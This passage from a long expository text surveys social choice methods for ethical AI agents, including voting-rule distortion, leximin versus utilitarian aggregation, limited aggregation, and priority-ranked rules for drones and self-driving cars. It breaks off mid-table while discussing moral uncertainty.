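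Randomised rules do much better. One of them, the harmonic rule of Craig Boutilier and colleagues, picks an option uniformly at random half of the time. Otherwise it gives each option 1 point for every first place, 1/2 for every second place, 1/3 for every third place and so on, and picks an option with probability proportional to its points. A person's third choice is worth at most 1/3 to them, because two other options are worth at least as much and the utilities sum to 1. An option's points are therefore at least equal to its total utility, so an option with a high total has a good chance of being picked.

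Let *W* be the highest total and *H* be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. The points add up to *nH*, so the half of the rule that uses points contributes at least *W*²/(2*nH*) to the expected total. The other half contributes *n*/(2*m*). For any *W*, their sum is at least *W* divided by the square root of *mH*, so the distortion is at most the square root of *mH*. For ten options this is about 5.4, compared with at least 41 for any deterministic rule.

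More elaborate rules reduce the distortion to the order of √*m*, and no rule can do better. Suppose √*m* options each have an equal share of the first choices. Any rule must give at least one of them a probability of 1/√*m* or less, and that may be the only option anyone cares about. All these guarantees hold on average over the random draw, so a single draw can still produce a very bad choice.

Growth rates are a poor guide to choices with only a few options, which are common. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) calculated the lowest distortion they could find for scoring rules, which award points by position, as the Borda rule does.

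| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| Chance of winning proportional to score | 1.5 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |

They also proved that the worst-case utilities have a simple form, in which each person values their top few options equally and the rest at zero. This gives a fast way to find, for a given set of rankings, the lottery over the options with the lowest worst-case ratio, and to calculate that ratio. On 7,742 real sets of rankings, the calculation took less than ten seconds on average. A designer could have an agent run it before each decision and ask people for more information only when the possible loss is large.

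### When utilities are distances

The bound is much lower if people and options are points in a space and each person's loss is their distance from the chosen option. Distortion is then the total distance to the chosen option divided by the smallest total for any option. Suppose clinic sites A and B are 2 km apart, one resident lives at B, and another lives halfway between them and ranks A first. The residents' distances add up to 3 km for A and 1 km for B. The rankings would be the same if the first resident lived halfway and the second lived at A, but the totals would be reversed. So no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, while a coin toss gives 2 on average in either case.

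*Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) sets out an argument that majority rule achieves a distortion of 3 when there are two options. Let *D* be the distance between A and B, and suppose that at least half of the *n* people prefer A. Each of them is at least *D*/2 from B, since otherwise B would be nearer, so the total distance to B is at least *nD*/4. Choosing A instead adds at most *D* for each person who prefers B, or at most *nD*/2 in all. That is at most twice the total distance to B, so the total distance to A is at most three times the total distance to B.

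This argument also explains why distances make rankings more informative. A's supporters may hardly care which site wins, but if the sites are far apart, those supporters must be far from both. The total distance to B therefore cannot be close to zero, which limits the ratio even when the totals for the two sites differ by many kilometres.

With more options, majorities can form a cycle, and no one proved until 2020 that some option is always within a factor of 3. A simple rule called Plurality Veto finds such an option. Each option starts with as many points as it has first choices. People then take turns removing a point from the option they rank lowest among those that still have points, and the last option with any points wins.

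The weakness of this approach is its assumption that a kilometre is the same burden for everyone. That is false for Cal, who cannot walk to the bus stop. If each person's burden were distance multiplied by an unknown personal factor, there would again be no bound on how badly a deterministic rule could do. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, defend the framework by arguing that the rule is not given the distances and must do well under all those that fit the rankings. This argument covers uncertainty about where people are, but not about how much distance matters to them.

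Randomised rules for distances improved quickly in 2026. The best guarantee had been 2.753 since 2024, and no rule can guarantee less than about 2.1126. Two papers reached 2.5 in August, Shah then reached 2.1441, and Cai and colleagues reached 2.1248, close to that limit. The last two results both relied heavily on proofs or ideas from OpenAI's GPT models. The new rules choose their probabilities so that few people would prefer any single challenger to the best of several random draws. One version guarantees 7/3 using only how often each option is the favourite within each group of three. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that a lottery between two options is enough to improve on 3.

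These guarantees apply to rules that pick one option. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) considers rules that output a complete ranking, where people may put different weights on each position. Distortion is then unbounded unless the weights are restricted or given to the rule as input.

### What inconsistent answers reveal

The analysis so far assumes that someone who barely prefers A reports A as reliably as someone who desperately wants it. Real people are less consistent when they are close to indifferent. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the measure to the training of language models and shows that this inconsistency provides information about how strongly people prefer an option. In its model, the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βd*)), where *d* is the person's utility for A minus their utility for B, and a higher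 *β* means less noise.

With *β* = 5, the 51 people who slightly prefer A in the earlier example would each choose it only about 52% of the time, while the other 49 would choose B more than 99% of the time. On average B would get about 73 votes out of 100, so majority rule would make the better choice.

Alipour and Goyal prove that under this kind of noise the Borda rule has a distortion of at most *β*(1 + *e*^(−*β*))/(1 − *e*^(−*β*)), however many options there are. The same bound holds for the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most majority contests. The bound is about 5.1 when *β* = 5. Plurality now does worse than both, because its distortion can grow with the number of options.

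The result relies on errors averaging out, so it is encouraging for an agent that polls a large population but of little use to one that decides for three people. It also assumes the same *β* for everyone. If Cal answers more erratically than Ann because the questions confuse her, the rule will treat Cal's preferences as weaker.

An agent might also have estimates of people's utilities without knowing how accurate they are. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that a deterministic rule can benefit from accurate estimates only by risking higher distortion if they are inaccurate. Relying on the estimates fully lowers the distortion from the order of *m*² to the order of *m* if they are accurate, but raises it to the order of *m*³ if they are not.

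### Options that arrive one at a time

Agents often have to decide before they have seen every option. Ghasemi and colleagues consider a committee that interviews applicants one by one. After each interview, the committee either keeps its current choice or switches to the new applicant, and it cannot return to anyone it has rejected. The members rank everyone seen so far, and each member's utilities over the full list sum to 1.

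For deterministic rules, the distortion now grows with the number of people as well as the number of options. In the worst case, half of the members who ranked the current choice first prefer each new applicant, and everyone else ranks the newcomer last. Whether or not the committee switches, its choice is then the favorite of half as many members as before. Eventually only one member ranks the chosen applicant first, and that member may be indifferent between all the applicants. With eight members and five applicants, the distortion can reach at least 25, compared with about 11.4 for the best scoring rule applied to all five at once.

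Randomising removes most of this penalty. Under the harmonic rule, a new applicant never increases an existing applicant's chance of being chosen, so the committee can keep every probability correct by switching to each new applicant with a suitable probability. The guarantee is the same as if all the applicants had arrived at once, provided that the order of arrival does not depend on the earlier random draws. If utilities are distances, the penalty is small even without randomising. The best deterministic guarantee lies between 3.61 and 4.24, compared with 3 when all the applicants arrive at once.

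### Worst cases and typical cases

The worst-case losses may almost never occur in practice. Ebadian and colleagues note that real rankings often lack the structure that the worst-case examples depend on. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) therefore study average losses in *Beyond the worst case*, assuming that every utility is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and some maximum, even picking an option at random has an average distortion of at most 2.

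But average distortion can also be high. Caragiannis and Fehrs also consider a population in which almost every utility is 0 and, on average, only one person values one option at 1. Nearly everyone is then indifferent and ranks the options arbitrarily, so the rankings give almost no information about which option matters. Every rule that uses only rankings has an average distortion on the order of *m* here, hardly better than choosing without the rankings. This case matters for ethical decisions because it describes one person with a serious need among many people who have little at stake.

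### Whether a lower total is a loss

Distortion assumes that utilities can be compared between people and that a higher total is better. Many defenders of rankings reject one or both assumptions. Someone who agrees with Arrow that comparisons between people have no meaning would also consider the totals of 26.01 and 73.99, and their ratio, meaningless. Someone who values majority rule as a fair procedure can accept the totals and still deny that choosing A was a mistake, because 51 people wanted it and each had one vote.

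Distortion still matters to anyone who gives total welfare even some weight, because it measures how much welfare can be lost by relying on rankings. A designer may decide that equal votes are worth a possible loss of two thirds of the achievable total, but should know that the loss could be that large. Sen's partial comparability is enough to settle the 51/49 example, because B has the higher total unless a unit of utility for A's supporters is worth more than 48 units for B's.

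Cai and colleagues cite a proof that, when utilities are distances, a rule with distortion *D* for average distance has a distortion of at most *D* + 2 for a wide range of other goals. One of these goals is to minimise the largest distance between any person and the chosen option, so a rule that guarantees a distortion of at most 3 for the average also guarantees at most 5 for the worst-off person.

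This reply does not help someone who rejects all comparisons between people, and the size of the welfare loss depends on how one makes those comparisons. The choice of scale also affects which rule looks best. Shah notes that rules designed for utilities that sum to 1 can perform poorly when utilities are distances, and vice versa, although some rules come close to the best guarantee in both settings. A designer who cites a distortion figure to support a ranking method therefore also has to defend the scale used to calculate it.

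## Comparing who is worse off without measuring by how much

A nurse may be certain that one patient is worse off than another without being able to say by how much. An agent that can make such level comparisons can combine people's separate rankings into what d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe as a single ordering of positions, where a position is one person's situation under one option. They compare separate rankings to disconnected contour maps, which level comparisons join together. The single ordering contains considerably more information, since four people and two options, without ties, allow 16 possible sets of separate rankings but 40,320 possible orderings of the eight positions.

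### An example with four people

Suppose an agent must choose between two weekly plans for a nurse who visits four patients. Under plan Y, each patient's well-being is 2 on a common scale. Plan X is better for Ann, Ben and Dee but worse for Cal. The table gives two versions of X.

| | Ann | Ben | Dee | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Plan X, first version | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 31 |
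| Plan X, second version | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 6.3 |

Leximin compares the worst-off person under each plan and ranks the plan where that person is better off higher. If the two are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. It ranks Y above X both times, because the worst-off person has 2 under Y but 1 or 0 under X.

Leximin needs only level comparisons, because each step depends on which of two positions is better, not on the size of the difference. But in both versions the order from best to worst is Ann, Ben and Dee under X, then everyone under Y, then Cal under X. An agent that knows only this order cannot tell the versions apart, so it must make the same choice in both. Yet X's total is almost four times Y's in the first version and lower than Y's in the second.

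### Why private scales do not help

Even if we measure each person's utility more finely on a separate scale, we still need to compare people, as the bus example showed. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds in this case, and *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof of the key step. Under the independence condition, a rule that ranks two options can use only two numbers for each person, their utilities for those options. Rescaling can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order, so the rule can depend only on how each person ranks the options.

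The same problem affects measures of inequality. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, points out that without comparisons between people, the only possible orderings of income distributions are dictatorial, which leaves no basis for an ethical measure of inequality.

### From two people to everyone

In 1976 Hammond also proposed an equity condition for conflicts between two people. Suppose a choice between two options affects only Ann and Cal, they prefer different options, and Cal is worse off than Ann under both. The condition requires choosing the option Cal prefers, regardless of how much Cal gains or Ann loses.

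Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved that a rule that is equitable in this sense in two-person conflicts must also be equitable in conflicts among larger groups, provided that it accepts all possible utilities and satisfies independence. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, use Hammond's argument to show that leximin is the only rule that satisfies his equity condition and independence, treats people alike, and obeys the strong Pareto principle, which says that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

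The first version of the example shows how the argument works. Each row below is better than the one above it.

| | Ann | Ben | Dee | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 1.9 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Step 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Step 3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Plan Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first three steps each affect only Cal and one other person, who stays better off than Cal, so they are acceptable under Hammond's condition. The last step makes everyone better off. Y is therefore better than X, although three people lose 8 each and Cal gains only 1. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can already object to step 1, where Ann gives up 8.1 so that Cal gains 0.2.

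The argument needs levels between 1 and 2. If the agent records well-being only in whole-number categories, Cal can rise just once, from 1 to 2, with no further gain to justify the losses to Ben and Dee. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2021), in *Ranking distributions of an ordinal variable*, show that Hammond's condition is much less closely tied to leximin when there are only a few categories. A rule may then give each category a value and add the values, as long as any rise from a lower category counts for more than any rise from a higher one. For example, it could value a rise from 1 to 2 at 1 and a rise from 2 to 10 at 0.9. Moving from X to Y would then gain 1 and lose 2.7, so the rule would pick X. The categories don't determine these values, so a designer would have to choose and defend them.

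### Levels lead to leximin, differences to totals

d'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without assuming Hammond's condition. They assume that the rule uses only the order of levels, and that people who are equally well off under both options do not affect the choice. They keep independence, equal treatment and the strong Pareto principle.

In any conflict where Cal is worse off than Ann under both options, the four levels from lowest to highest are Cal's worse one, Cal's better one, Ann's worse one and Ann's better one. A rule that uses only this order must give the same answer in every such conflict. That answer cannot be a tie, because a slight improvement to Cal's better level would leave the order unchanged, but the strong Pareto principle requires the improvement to count. The rule must therefore always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off person. The first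 policy leads to leximin and the second to its opposite, leximax, which gives priority to the best off. A minimal requirement of equity excludes leximax.

If the rule can instead compare differences in utility but not levels, the result is utilitarianism, which ranks options by total utility. The proof adapts an argument by John Milnor. Suppose two options have the same total, such as 1, 2, 6 and 3, 3, 3. Because only differences matter, we can subtract the same amount from a person's utility under both options without changing the ranking. Subtracting the smaller number in each pair leaves 0, 0, 3 and 2, 1, 0. It also doesn't matter which person has which utility, so we can reorder the second list as 0, 1, 2. Subtracting again leaves 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0, which contain the same numbers, so the options tie. If one option has a higher total, taking an equal share of the difference in totals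 from each person would make it tie with the other, so it must be better.

Such a rule adds gains and losses rather than levels of well-being, as Nebel (2023) explains in *The Sum of Well-Being*. Similarly, two objects at 2°C do not have a combined temperature of 4°C, although we can add the amounts by which they warm up. The distinction between adding changes and adding levels makes no difference to a choice that affects a fixed group of people, but it matters if the options would lead to populations of different sizes.

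Leximin and utilitarianism satisfy the same ethical conditions here and differ only in the information they use. Blackorby and Bossert report that, for three or more people, these conditions leave only leximin and rules that always prefer a higher total, even when both kinds of comparison are allowed.

A designer might choose leximin because utility levels are easier to judge than differences. d'Aspremont and Gevers reject this reason because they think that once one compares people at all, comparing only levels saves no real effort. The nurse who can rank patients but cannot quantify the gaps between them might disagree. But even if levels are easier to judge, that is not an ethical reason to ignore the size of a loss.

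### Following one position

Level comparisons also allow other rules if the designer no longer requires the choice to be independent of unaffected people. Louis Gevers (1979) and Kevin Roberts (1980) studied rules that use only the order of levels, treat people alike, obey the Pareto principle and are continuous, meaning that tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking. They showed that any such rule must rank options by the utility of whoever occupies one fixed position in the line from worst off to best off. That position has the power that a particular person, the dictator, has in Arrow's theorem.

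Maximin follows the worst-off position. In the example, it picks Y in both versions, while following any of the other three positions picks X in both. Maximin is indifferent between giving two people 1 and 2 and giving them 1 and 3, because the worst-off person has 1 either way. Leximin breaks this tie in favour of 1 and 3, but it is not continuous. Nebel (2021) shows in *Utils and Shmutils* that it switches to 1 and 2 if the first person's level in the 1 and 3 option falls below 1 by any amount. A negligible error in an agent's estimates could therefore reverse its choice.

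### Knowing who gains more

Knowing whose gain or loss is larger is also not enough to rank the totals. Suppose a third version of X gives Ann, Ben and Dee 3 each and Cal 0. In both the second and third versions, Cal loses more than anyone else gains. But X's total is 6.3 in the second version and 9 in the third, compared with 8 for Y.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, considers rules that can use only the order of people's gains and losses between the two options being compared. Roberts proves that any such rule that also meets the counterparts of Arrow's conditions must add the utilities of two particular people and ignore everyone else.

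Other options can provide the missing information. Suppose a further plan would raise Ann above her level in X by as much as Ben gains from X. Ann's total gain in moving from Y to that plan would then equal her and Ben's combined gain from X. The agent can compare that gain with Cal's loss, and with enough such plans it could compare any totals. Roberts notes that the usual argument for utilitarianism relies on this step, so the argument uses information about options that independence was supposed to make irrelevant.

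### Comparing claims one person at a time

John Rawls gave the best-known ethical argument for giving priority to the worst off. He argued in 1971 that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, and he objected that adding up welfare treats a gain to one person as compensation for a loss to another. Rawls meant his principle for the main institutions of society, so it does not directly support using leximin to plan a nurse's week. He also compared people by their share of "primary goods", such as basic liberties and resources that everyone is presumed to want, rather than by their utility. An agent could apply leximin to an index of such goods if it could tell who has more overall.

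T. M. Scanlon argued in a 1998 book that we should be able to justify our principles to each person, which means comparing individual objections one at a time instead of adding them together. This supports leximin only if the strength of a person's claim depends entirely on how badly off that person would be. If it depends on how much the person stands to gain or lose, Ann has a stronger claim than Cal in the first version of the example (8 against 1), while Cal has the strongest claim in the second (2 against 0.1). An agent that satisfied the strongest claim would choose X in the first version and Y in the second. It wouldn't have to add anything up, but it would need difference comparisons.

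That procedure can leave everyone worse off over a series of choices. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal all start at 10. The first change gives Ann 3 and takes 2 from each of the others, the second does the same for Ben, and the third does the same for Cal. Each change satisfies the largest single claim, but everyone ends at 9. Leximin would rule out the first change because it lowers the worst-off level from 10 to 8.

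The main objection to both approaches is that the number of people affected should matter. In the first version, leximin would still pick Y if a million people each stood to lose 8 so that Cal could gain 1. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two judgements. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Adding up all claims conflicts with the second judgement, and considering only the strongest claim conflicts with the first.

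Voorhoeve's solution is a form of limited aggregation that adds up only relevant claims. A weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if it is close enough in strength to be relevant. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers, Relevance and the Workings of Non-Aggregative Reasoning* observes that even writers who usually refuse to add claims admit that aggregation may have a role in such cases. In the second version of the example, gains of 0.1 are probably irrelevant to a loss of 2, so Cal would have priority over any number of people in Ann's position. A utilitarian would side against Cal once there were more than 20 such people.

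Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a dilemma. On some versions, a losing group can become the winner when both groups gain claims, even though it gains fewer and weaker ones. On others, two groups that would each lose separately can win when combined against the two groups that beat them. An agent could then help different people depending on whether it handled two emergencies separately or together. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart replies that limited aggregation can avoid the first problem, which would be devastating, and that the second is unavoidable but less serious. Even if Hart is right, a designer would still have to decide which emergencies the agent should consider together.

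Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for worse-off people, but don't always put those benefits first. One prioritarian rule adds the square roots of people's well-being, so each extra unit of a person's well-being counts for less than the one before. The table shows the choice between Y and each of the three versions of X under each approach, with claims measured by the size of the gain or loss.

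| Approach | Information needed | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Order of levels | Y | Y | Y |
| Largest single claim | Order of gains and losses | X | Y | Y |
| Limited aggregation | Relative sizes of gains and losses, and a cut-off for relevance | X | Y | X if a gain of 1 is relevant to a loss of 2, otherwise Y |
| Highest total | Relative sizes of gains and losses | X | Y | X |
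| Highest total of square roots | Relative sizes of gains and losses, levels, and a zero point | X | Y | Y |

### What full comparability leaves out

The square-root rule needs a zero point, which even full comparability of levels and differences does not provide. Adding 100 to everyone's well-being under both plans preserves every comparison of levels and differences, but in the third version it changes which plan the rule picks. Before the addition, the square roots total 5.20 for X and 5.66 for Y, so the rule picks Y. Afterward they total 40.45 for X and 40.40 for Y, so it picks X.

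Roberts warns that any rule based only on these comparisons must ignore some facts that seem important. It cannot take into account whether everyone is in abject poverty or extremely rich, because adding a constant to everyone's number turns one situation into the other. It also cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Suppose a designer judges 10 each for two people to be exactly as good as 8 for one and 14 for the other. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 shows that 10 each must also be as good as 9 and 12, and doubling them and subtracting 10 shows that it must be as good as 6 and 18. A designer who accepts the first trade-off but thinks 6 and 18 is too unequal cannot express that view without measuring absolute levels.

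Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones that are unavailable. An agent can try to estimate the second kind. One method, which he credits to Sen, extends the Borda rule by giving 0 to the lowest level that anyone has under any option, 1 to the next lowest, and so on. In all three versions of the example, Cal gets 0 and the others get 2 each under X, while everyone gets 1 under Y. X therefore wins by 6 to 4 every time. Leximin picks Y every time from the same information, so the result here depends more on the choice of method than on anything the agent has learned about the patients.

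### Rules without numbers

These restrictions come from Sen's method, which requires a rule to give the same answer after certain changes to the utility numbers. In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) describes such invariance conditions as making some types of information inadmissible. The usual justification is that the numbers contain more detail than well-being does, so a rule should ignore the excess.

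Nebel replies by removing the numbers. In his qualitative framework, a rule applies directly to levels of well-being, and if well-being is only ordinal, those levels have only an order. That leaves no excess detail to ignore, and moving everyone to different levels in the same order is a real change in how well their lives go. A rule may still treat the change as irrelevant, but that requires an ethical argument and does not follow from how we measure well-being.

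This allows a rule that Nebel calls Headcount-then-Leximin, which ranks options by how many people are above a special level and breaks ties with leximin. The rule treats people alike, obeys the strong Pareto principle and ignores unaffected people, yet it is neither leximin nor leximax. It uses only level comparisons. Nebel compares it to a collector who keeps only rocks above a certain hardness, which requires an order of hardness but no units.

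If the special level is 5, this rule picks X in the first version of the example, because X puts three people above that level and Y puts none. In the second version, neither plan puts anyone above it, so leximin breaks the tie in favour of Y.

A similar rule avoids Arrow's result even without level comparisons. It gives each person a separate threshold and counts how many people are above their own. Nebel argues that this does not compare anyone's well-being with anyone else's. But the rule counts one person's crossing a threshold as equal to another's, so it compares people in some other respect, and Baccelli's point about the Borda rule applies here too.

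Defenders of the invariance conditions can appeal to the more general principle that a ranking should not change if every relation among levels of well-being stays the same. They can argue that we could never tell which of two such situations we were in, so the correct ranking might be unknowable. Nebel answers that the correct ranking need not be fully knowable, and that we may sometimes judge which option is better before we know how well off each person is. Defenders can also argue that there is no real difference between situations that nobody could tell apart. Nebel disagrees, because a world where an evil demon produces all our experiences would be a different world even though we cannot rule out that we live in it.

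Nebel accepts that rejecting the principle has drawbacks. It means accepting special levels that nothing in the structure of well-being distinguishes from other levels, and possibly facts about welfare that nobody could detect. It also removes a reason to exclude absurd rules, such as one that assigns everyone an arbitrary utility function and adds the results. Nebel regards simplicity as one consideration among several, and thinks a strong independent case for a rule can outweigh it.

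The objection about knowledge is more serious for an agent than for a theory of what is better, because the agent has to apply its rule. A designer could define the special level in observable terms, such as being able to wash and eat without help. Roberts would count such a norm as extra information about well-being, while Nebel would treat it as part of the ethical rule. Either way, someone has to set the level, and a small change to it can have a large effect. If the level were 2.05 instead of 5, the agent would choose X in the second version, so three people would gain 0.1 each and Cal would lose 2.

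## Ranking duties and values in an order of priority

Many designs for ethical machines use a priority order instead of measuring anyone's welfare. The designer ranks things that matter, such as not injuring people and not damaging property, and the agent compares its options on each item in turn, starting at the top. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, a robot must obey orders unless that would harm a human, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two laws.

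### An aircraft that picks the least serious violation

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe an agent that controls an uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight it uses plans that its programmers have already checked against the rules of the air. If those plans fail or none applies, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means a more serious violation. The agent compares two plans in three steps:

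1. The plan whose most serious violation has the lower rank is better.
2. If those ranks are equal, the plan with fewer violations of that rank is better.
3. If the counts are also equal, the agent repeats the comparison at the next rank down.

In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land.

| Landing place | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
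| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent rules out the field with people because only that option has a violation of rank 5. The other two options tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has a violation of rank 3, so the agent lands on the road. The procedure resembles leximin, except that it starts with the most serious violation instead of the worst-off person.

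The main advantage of this design is that one can prove what the agent will do. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) prove that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. They use model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program. Dennis and Slavkovik explain in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that a random component replaced the planner and produced plans with every combination of violations. In a scenario where another aircraft approaches head-on, each proof took less than half a minute. Priority orders remain in use for similar reasons. *Formal Raising* (2026), which applies ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, includes an adjustable priority structure for resolving conflicts and explaining the result.

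The proof doesn't show that the ranking is right, so Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, recommend testing the ranking separately on scenarios where people agree about the answer. For example, the aircraft should land on a public road only if no empty field is available. The agent ignores how badly a plan violates a concern, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a crowd.

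### Rulebooks for automated vehicles

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, add degrees of violation in a method developed for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule assigns a number to every possible course of events, with zero for compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will at least brake as hard as it can.

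The designer then ranks the rules, but may leave some pairs unranked. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. A car may cross a double line to avoid an obstacle, because avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane.

The order of the rules can change what an agent does and how bad the outcome is. In one planning experiment, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead and could not stop in time. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed.

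Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. They estimate that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They argue that national or global regulations should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers.

### Saving a life or giving out chocolates

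*Différentiation des modalités du Bien* (Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot, 2023) states a similar rule for ethical values in general. In its example, a doctor can either treat a patient, which saves a life, or give chocolates to eleven patients. Treatment scores 10 for life and 0 for pleasure, written (10, 0), while the chocolates score (0, 11).

Adding the scores favours the chocolates by 11 to 10. Giving life a larger weight would reverse this, but enough extra patients would favour the chocolates again, whatever the weight. The Pareto principle, applied to values instead of people, gives no answer because each option is better on one value. If life ranks above pleasure, the doctor should treat the patient.

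Their rule prefers one option to another if it meets two conditions:

- It scores higher on at least one value.
- For every value on which it scores lower, there is a higher-ranked value on which it scores higher.

If no value ranks above any other, the rule reduces to the Pareto principle. If the values form a complete ranking, the rule compares options by the highest value on which they differ, just as alphabetical order depends on the first letter that differs. If only some values are ranked against each other, the rule sometimes gives no answer. For example, if honesty is a third value that is unranked against life, the rule does not rank an option that is better for life against one that is more honest.

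Gervois and colleagues prove that the rule never contradicts itself if the ranking of values is consistent. Suppose the rule ranked A above B and also B above A. Take a value favouring A that no other value favouring A outranks. Because the rule ranks B above A, some higher-ranked value must favour B. Because the rule also ranks A above B, a still higher value must favour A, which contradicts the choice of the first value. A longer argument shows that if the rule ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.

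The proof requires that the ranking of values have no cycles. If freedom ranks above comfort, comfort above privacy, privacy above safety, and safety above freedom, then an option better for freedom and privacy both beats and loses to one better for comfort and safety.

The rule also assumes that someone has given each option a single score on each value. Gervois and colleagues acknowledge that the 11 for chocolates comes from adding one unit of pleasure for each of eleven patients. The same problem arises for life if one treatment would give Ann 10 more years and another would give Ben and Cal 6 more years each. Ranking life above pleasure doesn't settle which treatment to choose, so the designer still has to decide how to compare people, such as by favoring the highest total or the largest single claim.

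### When two options are unranked

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that agents making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. He relies on proofs that several plausible principles for comparing populations of different sizes together rank outcomes in a cycle, so any complete ranking must violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a violation into an agent while people disagree about which principle to give up.

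He proposes either leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked or assigning probabilities to the possible answers. Neither removes the conflict entirely. Suppose three principles require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. At least two of these comparisons must stay open. If only C and A are left unranked, the other two comparisons still imply that A is better than C. With probabilities, every complete ranking still violates at least one principle, so at least one of the three must have a one-in-three chance or more of being violated.

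Gaps in a ranking can come from disagreement about principles, but also from values that a person cannot weigh on one scale, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. If the two options were equally good, a slightly higher income in the second country would settle the choice. For many people it would not, so the options are unranked rather than tied. They worry that an agent with a complete ranking would steer people towards one such outcome before they had formed a preference.

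A common objection is that someone could exploit an agent with gaps in its ranking. Suppose an agent managing a care home prefers a garden to a smaller garden but ranks neither against a minibus. It might swap the garden for the minibus and then the minibus for the smaller garden, ending up with something worse than it started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a solution in which the agent never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. This requires the agent to remember its earlier choices.

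The agent also needs a way to act when no option is clearly best. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good, looking harder for a clearly better option, or doing research to break the tie. He considers none of these ideal. Asking a person doesn't help when an aircraft's brakes have just failed, and doing nothing leaves the doctor's patient untreated. If the agent can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it can choose the likeliest when the lead is large enough and ask a person otherwise.

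The response to a gap in the ranking should depend on why the gap exists. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave some choices to manufacturers, such as whether a car passing an obstacle should stay in its lane or leave more room. In the aircraft system, a gap could arise by accident. Dennis and colleagues note that when two situations with separate rankings overlap, the agent may not know how a concern from one compares with a concern from the other. A designer should fix such a gap, but a random choice may be reasonable if two people have strong claims that nobody can rank. In either case, the agent should first discard any option that is worse than another.

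Even a ranking without gaps can be hard to use quickly. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) considers CP-nets, which store conditional preferences such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. CP-nets need no numbers, but computing which of two options ranks higher can take a very long time. Loreggia and colleagues warn that such a delay may be unacceptable in an emergency.

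### Uncertainty between moral theories

Some moral theories rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. The philosopher William MacAskill calls these ordinal theories and has proposed a way to use them when someone is unsure which theory is true. That person scores the options under each theory by the Borda rule, then weights each score by how likely the theory is to be true.

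In MacAskill's example, a judge believes a defendant is innocent but expects an acquittal to cause a deadly riot. A retrial would lead to an acquittal later, when a riot is less likely. The judge gives some credence to each of three theories.

| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
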